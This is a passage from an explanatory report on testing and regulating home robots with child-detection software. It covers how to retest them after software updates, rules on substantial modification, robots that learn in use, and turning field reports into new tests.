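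Small makers could also share the cost of the most difficult component. In October 2026 the UK proposed considering whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that several vehicle makers could use it without repeating the whole assessment. The drawbacks it listed were requirements that are hard to divide, suppliers that withhold information, and doubt about who is legally responsible. A supplier could similarly sell an assessed child-detection unit to robot makers. But a unit tested with cameras 80 cm above the floor might miss a child when fitted to a robot half as tall, so each maker would still have to test the finished product.

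### What an update does to a pass

The 1,500 trials in the robot's safety case take a little over six weeks. If the maker releases an update every month and the laboratory repeats all the trials each time, it will never catch up. The committee therefore has to decide which changes need which tests.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language in the phone app | Nothing, if the safety software is separate | A check that the safety software is unchanged |
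| Top speed raised from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s | Stopping distance, which rises from 27.5 to 36 cm, and contact force | Braking, force and encounter tests |
| Retrained camera model | Recognition in any condition | A comparison with the old model, new recordings and a day of physical tests |
| New task, such as carrying pans from the hob | The hazards themselves | The hazard analysis and the safety case, followed by new tests |

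The first row is easy to misuse. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, began after an update to how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A maker should have to show that the safety software is separate, and run some complete trips even when the change looks harmless.

For a retrained model, the usual tool is a regression set, which is a fixed collection of scenes that developers run on both the old version and the new one. It should include every failure found so far. Suppose the set has 5,000 difficult recorded scenes. The old model misses the child in 40 of them and the new one in 31, because the update has fixed 12 failures and introduced 3. If the update made no overall difference, each of those 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of three or fewer new failures would then be

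(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 1.8%.

The new model is therefore probably better on these scenes. The three new failures still matter, because they could all involve children in striped pyjamas. Engineers should look at each one before the release, and a committee could block any update that introduces a new kind of severe failure, regardless of the total number of failures.

The maker's engineers will gradually tune the model to a set of recordings they use every month, so the laboratory also needs recordings the maker has never seen. Replaying 1,500 new encounters at five seconds each takes about two hours, and the 5,000 regression scenes take another seven. With the one-day physical test of 48 runs, the total is about two days, which is short enough for monthly updates.

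Replays are limited, however, because the recordings show what the cameras saw while an older version was driving. If the new version would have slowed down earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened. A replay can therefore show whether the model recognizes the child, but checking that the robot avoids a collision requires a simulation or a physical test.

The maker can reduce the remaining risk by sending the update to 1,000 robots first. If each robot meets a child once a day, the permitted miss rate of 1 in 500 means about two misses a day. If the update has made recognition ten times worse, there will be about 20 a day, and the maker can withdraw it after a day or two. If the maker sent the same update to all 100,000 robots, it would cause about 2,000 misses and two serious injuries on the first day. The bumper can count contacts automatically, but somebody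 has to check which were with children and which were with objects such as chair legs.

### What the rules require after an update

UL 5500, a 2018 American standard, covers remote updates to software that affects a product's safety or its compliance with the safety standard for that type of product. It also covers hardware compatibility, which would matter if the maker sent new driving software to robots with older brakes. UL 5500 doesn't replace that product standard, which would have to specify how to test whether a retrained model still recognizes children.

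Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a product takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified product or the part affected. A physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety, the original risk assessment did not foresee it, and it creates or changes a hazard or raises the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use don't count. The Machinery Regulation defines the term more narrowly, as a change that the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned and that requires new protective measures.

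These definitions work well when a repair company fits a stronger motor. They are less useful for the original maker's monthly updates, because the maker can plan for them in its first risk assessment and then argue that none is substantial. The maker remains responsible for the robot's safety, but neither definition specifies which tests a laboratory should repeat.

Vehicle rules are stricter. UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates, and a paper summarized on GlobalAutoRegs states that retraining a safety system produces a new version that needs new validation and assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 an audited management system for AI that would avoid re-approval of each model update. That would save a lot of work, but a maker with excellent procedures can still release a model that misses children in hooded towels. Such an audit could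 reasonably reduce retesting, but it shouldn't replace the regression set.

### Products that learn in use

If each of the 100,000 robots keeps learning in its own flat, there will soon be 100,000 versions of the software, and no laboratory can test them all. Cars avoid this problem because their regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, according to the same paper on GlobalAutoRegs. Developers collect data from the fleet, retrain the model centrally and release it as a new version.

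A home robot could follow the same rule for child detection and still learn where the family keeps its laundry. Even this learning can affect safety. If the robot learns that the shortest route runs close to the sofa, it will pass the child's hiding place 20 times a day. The speed limit near furniture therefore has to apply on any route the robot learns, and the laboratory should test a robot that has spent several weeks in a furnished flat.

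Some rules allow more learning if the maker describes it beforehand. Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the maker specified and documented them for the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical devices get plans for future changes approved. For the home robot, such a plan could let the model adapt to the flat's lighting but require the robot to return to the factory version whenever it fails a nightly check on stored images. The images would have to include children in many kinds of clothing, or a robot that had adapted to one child might become worse at recognizing visitors.

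### From field reports to new tests

How quickly a maker discovers a problem depends on what it counts. A robot that never detects a child under a blanket would miss one about 20,000 times a year across 100,000 homes and still be within the permitted miss rate of 1 in 500.

| What the maker counts | Reports |
|---|---|
| Every contact that the bumper records | 55 a day |
| Contacts that a parent reports, if 1 in 100 does so | About 1 every two days |
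| Serious injuries, at 1 in 1,000 misses | 1 every 18 days |

If it takes three similar reports for someone to notice a pattern, parents' reports could reveal it within a week. Injury reports would take almost two months, and three children would have been injured by then. Yet the law mostly concerns serious harm. American companies must tell the CPSC within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The EU requires makers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, but neither rule requires them to report every gentle bump.

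The UN driving rules require makers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft's injury threshold, based on medical attention, could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing reporting scheme, which the agency planned in 2026 to renew with changes. Too many trivial reports can hide the important ones, but sorting reports by severity is a better remedy than excluding minor injuries, because a minor injury can have the same cause as a serious one.

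The European Commission wants to add "leading indicators", which reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. It tested two on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At telling crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88 and the time remaining before a collision scored 0.83, while guessing would score 0.5. A comparable indicator for the home robot would be the gap it leaves when it stops for a child. If the average gap shrinks from 40 to 25 cm after an update, the maker should investigate even if nobody has complained.

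A report becomes a useful test only if someone can reproduce the event. The robot could keep the last ten seconds of sensor data before each contact and send them to the maker if the family agrees. Engineers would rebuild the scene, check that the current version fails in it and add variations, such as other blankets. Reproducing failures will be harder when a single model handles everything from camera images to movement. Japan has asked the UN group to consider such systems, partly because their failures are difficult to reproduce and explain.

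Manufacturers learn lessons from the field long before the rules reflect them. The UN group expects to deliver interim drafts of its amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to its mandate on GlobalAutoRegs. One of the Commission's proposals would explicitly link findings in the field to corrective action and a review of the approval. A separate UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026.

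A standards committee could avoid part of this delay by keeping its test cases in a separate list that it revises every three months. The standard would contain the requirement and the rules for adding a case. If a parent reported that the robot had removed the basket in front of the kitchen, the response might look like this.

| Step | Possible time after the report |
|---|---|
| The maker stops its robots from moving objects out of doorways | 3 days |
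| The maker adds the scene to its regression set | 2 weeks |
| The committee adds the scene to the shared list | 3 months |
| The committee revises the standard itself | Several years |

The first two steps protect only families who own that maker's robot. A neighbour's robot from another company may keep moving baskets until the scene is on the shared list, so makers should have to report such events to the committee even when nobody was hurt.
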